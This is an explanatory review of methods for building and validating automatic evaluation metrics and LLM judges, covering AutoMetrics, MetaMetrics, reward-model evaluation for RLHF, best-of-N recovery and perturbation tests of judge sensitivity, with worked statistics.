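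The program then adds MetricBank, a collection of 48 existing metrics ranging from BLEU to large reward models. Running all of them would take a lot of computation, so a search model shortens the list by comparing each metric's written description with the task. A language model then selects the final 30 candidates.

The third step weights the candidates by partial least squares regression. Let X be the table of metric scores, with one column per metric, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let y be the human labels. The method looks for weights w, whose squares add up to 1, that maximize

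cov(Xw, y)²

In the solution, each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the labels. If three metrics correlate with the labels at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their weights are 0.71, 0.57 and 0.42. A simple regression then converts the weighted sum to the scale of the labels. The program keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, positive or negative, and repeats the calculation with only those. Finally, it drops any generated judge with a negative weight. Existing metrics can keep negative weights because a measure of length, for example, may reasonably count against conciseness.

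Ordinary regression would be a poor choice because, with 30 metrics and 40 labels, it could fit the noise almost perfectly, for instance by giving two similar metrics large weights of opposite sign. Partial least squares avoids this, but it gives full weight to each of two nearly identical metrics.

Ryan and colleagues compared the result with several simpler methods. One runs all the existing metrics and picks the one with the highest Kendall correlation on the validation labels. If a task has no references, it runs only the 19 metrics that don't need them. Another method gives a judge the same instructions as the human raters. The table shows Kendall correlations on the test data, with both the judge and AutoMetrics using Qwen3-32B. MetaMetrics is an earlier method of combining metrics.

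| Task | Labelled items | Best existing metric | MetaMetrics | Judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 360 | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 20,324 | 0.327 | 0.204 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.193 | −0.214 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code edits | 5,204 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 72 | 0.074 | −0.119 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

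AutoMetrics came first on all five tasks, but picking one existing metric did nearly as well on chatbot helpfulness and code edits. AutoMetrics beat that method by much more on product descriptions and travel plans, for which nobody had designed a metric. On travel plans, having a model choose three criteria and then scoring each one separately reached 0.353, almost as high as AutoMetrics.

The two largest gains are the least certain. The program trained on 57 of the 100 product descriptions, which leaves at most 43 for testing. With 43 items, a Kendall correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1. The paper's confidence intervals don't include this error because they only measure variation across five runs of the program on the same data, so the interval for the best existing metric, which gives the same scores every time, is ±0.00.

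The results also depend on the underlying model. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics had a correlation of −0.034 on travel plans, while the simple judge had 0.199. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics built with one model do worse when another model runs them. A team that replaces its judge model therefore needs to select its metrics again, even if its product and users stay the same.

In tests with 5 to 640 training labels, the correlation levelled off at about 80 labels. That may be enough to build a metric, but it is too few to measure the metric's quality precisely. With fewer than 80 labels, the program uses only its generated judges, because a weak existing metric can match a small set of labels by chance. Even when it could choose freely, the program rarely picked traditional metrics. Of the 125 metrics it selected in 25 runs, 103 were generated judges and 20 were reward models.

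### When combining metrics beats picking one

*MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) combines several metrics into one score fitted to human ratings, using two methods. The first is a weighted sum. A program tries some sets of weights, uses the results to predict which untried sets might agree better with the ratings, and tries those next. The second, XGBoost, builds decision trees, so the effect of one metric can depend on the scores of the others.

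The table compares the better of the two with the best single metric in the paper's main results and with a plain average. The translation figures are averages of several correlations and accuracies, and the rest are Kendall correlations.

| Task | Best single metric | Plain average | MetaMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, older metrics only | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.210 |
| Summaries, with language-model metrics | 0.422 | – | 0.447 |
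| Answers to questions | 0.494 | 0.449 | 0.536 |
| Translation with references | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| Translation without references | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.805 |

For summaries and answers, Winata and colleagues fitted the combination on 30% of a data set and tested it on the other 70%. For translation, they fitted it on WMT data from 2020 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023, which included a language pair that was not in the training data. On this harder test, MetaMetrics only matched the best individual metric. Where references existed, a simple baseline that took a weighted average did slightly better than both, at 0.827. The tasks also differ, so the later test date may not be why the advantage disappeared. On image captions, combinations fitted to one data set still beat every individual metric on another, though by less than combinations fitted to the data set being tested.

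A short calculation shows when combining should help. Suppose k metrics each correlate with human ratings at r, and any two of them correlate with each other at c. Their average then correlates with the human ratings at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If five metrics each have a correlation of 0.4 with human ratings, their average has a correlation of 0.60 when the metrics correlate with each other at 0.3, but only 0.44 when they correlate at 0.8. Averaging similar metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, therefore gains little. Averaging can also lower the correlation when one metric is much better than the rest. For example, if one metric has a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings, another has 0.2, and they correlate with each other at 0.3, their average has a correlation of only 0.50. Fitted weights can avoid this loss, but fitting them requires enough labels.

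The AutoMetrics development data fit this pattern. Using five metrics instead of one raised the correlation from 0.353 to 0.474 on product descriptions and from 0.232 to 0.275 on simplified sentences. On chatbot helpfulness, where the candidates included strong reward models, one metric did as well as five (0.393 with one, 0.387 with five).

MetaMetrics probably had negative correlations in the earlier table because it had too few labels. Ryan and colleagues used the XGBoost version, which is flexible enough to fit the noise in 57 labels, and they gave it metrics that Winata and colleagues had chosen for other tasks.

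### Predicting the quality of trained models

Developers use reward models to train language models as well as to rank them. A reward model that agrees with human votes should produce a better chatbot. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which measures of agreement predict how good the chatbot will be.

Frick and colleagues had one chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all of them. For each prompt, each reward model's highest-scoring response became the good example and a randomly chosen lower-ranked one became the bad example. They then trained nine copies of the chatbot, each on one reward model's examples, to make the good responses more likely than the bad ones. They entered the copies on Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days on these and a few models without this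 training.

The untrained chatbot scored 1,178 and the nine copies scored between 1,172 and 1,216, with margins of about 10 points either way. Five of the copies scored higher than the untrained chatbot. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest-scoring copy, and one with 8 billion parameters produced the second best.

Separately, Frick and colleagues measured how well each reward model agreed with 16,038 earlier Arena votes on 20 other systems. Accuracy on individual battles was the best predictor of a copy's later score, with a correlation of 0.77. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations between the reward model's ranking of the 20 systems and the human ranking barely predicted that score. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it.

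This need not contradict the evidence from leaderboards, where accuracy on single battles was a poor guide to how well a judge ranks systems, because the reward model had a different task. In training, it only chose among 16 responses by the same chatbot to the same prompt, so how it ranked other systems hardly mattered.

Nine models are too few for firm conclusions. A correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.95, and a correlation of zero has an interval of −0.66 to 0.66. Frick and colleagues also compared 49 combinations of measure and prompt category on the human votes alone, so the best result is likely to be somewhat inflated. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any category, but the increase is small enough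 to be due to chance.

Later studies have looked for better predictors. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests reward models separately on six aspects of preference and reports that the results correlate strongly with how well language models are aligned. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse because it counts every reward model error as harmful, although different errors affect training differently.

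A metric can be useful for improving a system even if its agreement is low. Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics to improve an airline assistant that changes bookings for simulated customers. They built the metric from attempts at 25 tasks, using each attempt's true outcome instead of a human label. Its Kendall correlation with the true outcomes was only about 0.25. A program then rewrote the assistant's instructions to raise its score on the metric. On 25 other tasks, the assistant's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the program used the true outcomes directly. The four-point difference is one task in 25, so the two methods did about equally well.

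### What users do

The labels for code edits in the AutoMetrics comparison record whether programmers accepted or rejected each edit, so they are closer to ordinary use than ratings are. AutoMetrics had the highest correlation on this data, but it was only 0.145.

Even a perfect metric can't reach a tau-b of 1 on yes-or-no labels. If people accept half the edits and the metric never gives two edits the same score, the highest possible tau-b is 0.71. A value of 0.145 then means that the metric scores an accepted edit above a rejected one about 60% of the time. This is better than chance but too weak to predict what one programmer will do. It might still be enough to compare two coding assistants over thousands of edits, if the errors don't favour one of them.

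In a live product test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the groups' behavior, such as whether users return the following week. Frick and colleagues' experiment was similar in that visitors didn't know which model they were using, but it measured votes instead of later use.

A company that keeps the results of its past product tests can use them to check a metric. Each test gives one pair of versions with a known winner, so the company can count how often the metric ranks the winner higher. This check is rough, because few companies would have enough comparable tests. If a metric ranks the winner higher in 16 of 20 tests, its long-run accuracy could be from about 56% to 94%.

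### Choosing the best of several responses

Some products generate several responses to a request and show the user only the one that a judge scores highest. The judge therefore has to distinguish better from worse responses to the same prompt. A correlation pooled across prompts can be high even if the judge does this poorly, because it also rises when the judge gives lower scores on hard prompts.

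Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect on 5,000 Arena prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores released with the data, not with human votes on the responses, so the results may differ for voters.

The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain that the judge achieves:

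recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

Each term is an average reference score. If random choices average 0.60, the best responses average 0.80 and the judge's choices average 0.64, recovery is 20%.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses. The correlation within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, was 0.27. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

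Most of the variation in scores was between prompts, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference scores. The overall correlation of 0.47 is therefore mostly agreement about which prompts got good responses. These figures imply that differences within prompts contribute only about 0.06 of it. A judge that gave all four responses to a prompt the same score could still have an overall correlation of more than 0.41, although it would be choosing between those responses at random.

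Ties made the problem worse, as the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs. Comparing responses directly can help. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad response and were very easy. But in a stricter test with four responses and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response.

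Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation and recovery rank the judges in the same order, so in this small comparison, an evaluator who chose a judge by overall correlation would have picked the right one. But the evaluator would have been wrong to expect a large gain from Gemini 2.5 Flash because its correlation of 0.47 looks respectable.

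Overall correlation can also rise without any improvement in the judge's choices. Rescaling the judges' scores to match the reference scores more closely raised the correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because rescaling doesn't change which response scores highest. Adding a deliberately bad response for each prompt in the main test raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating good responses. An evaluator should therefore test a judge on the kind of responses it will choose between. In a pilot that drew four responses from a single model, the correlation was 0.70 and recovery only 2.2%, but the pilot covered just 24 prompts.

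### Changing responses in known ways

Another way to test a judge is to edit a text so that its quality changes in a known way, and check whether the verdict changes. Agreement with votes may not reveal that a judge overlooks a problem if the problem is rare. If 5 battles in 100 depend on an exaggerated claim, a judge that ignores exaggeration and decides those battles at random loses only two or three points of agreement.

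Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, studied this error, in which scientific claims go further than their evidence. For example, removing "over 60" from "The drug may reduce pain in adults over 60" makes the claim cover more people, and replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" makes it more certain. Other edits, such as changing the formatting or the order of the clauses, should not change the claim.

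Three people labelled 478 edits without knowing what each was meant to do. The researchers kept an edit only if most of its labels matched its purpose and the labellers agreed well enough on edits of that kind. This left 246 edits that exaggerated a claim and 96 that were harmless. Two kinds of edit that were meant to be harmless, which added words or detail, were dropped because the labellers disagreed about whether they changed the claim.

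Seven judges then graded the sentences. A judge that never changes its verdict is perfectly stable but useless, so the researchers measured two things:

- invariance, the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same;
- sensitivity, the share of exaggerating edits after which it changes.

They turned each judge's grades into verdicts with a separate threshold that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges reacted to 31.9% of exaggerations (a sensitivity of 0.319) and 5.5% of harmless edits (an invariance of 0.945). Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

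All seven judges were more sensitive to changes that broadened a claim than to changes that made it more certain, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. Removing a word like "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. Coarse grades may explain some of the low sensitivity, since a judge can detect a change and still give the same grade. The study covers only one kind of error in single sentences, so it doesn't show how well judges detect other faults in long responses.

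Ryan and colleagues ran a similar test on AutoMetrics and got much higher success rates. They had a language model make outputs worse, and AutoMetrics gave the worse version a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the task. Their edits could damage the whole output, and any drop in the score counted as a success, whereas Chen and colleagues changed a few words and required a change of verdict. The edits also need checking, because when a person rated some of the simplified sentences, about one in six of those that the model was supposed to have made worse didn't get a lower rating.

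Chen and colleagues also tested how much agreement a method can reach without understanding the responses. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, then used them to predict which of two responses people or benchmark designers had preferred. The predictors matched 67.4% of human votes on MT-Bench and 62.4% of the labels on RewardBench, where random guessing would match 50%. On RM-Bench, whose designers deliberately varied the style of both good and bad responses, the predictors matched only 54.7% of the labels.

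The 67.4% is a more useful baseline than 50%, though voters didn't necessarily choose by appearance, because better responses may also tend to be longer. GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench, excluding ties, is well above this baseline, although the two figures may not cover the same comparisons. A judge that matched 68% of those votes would barely improve on predictions from length and formatting. An evaluator can calculate this baseline for any set of votes before choosing a metric, without collecting new labels.
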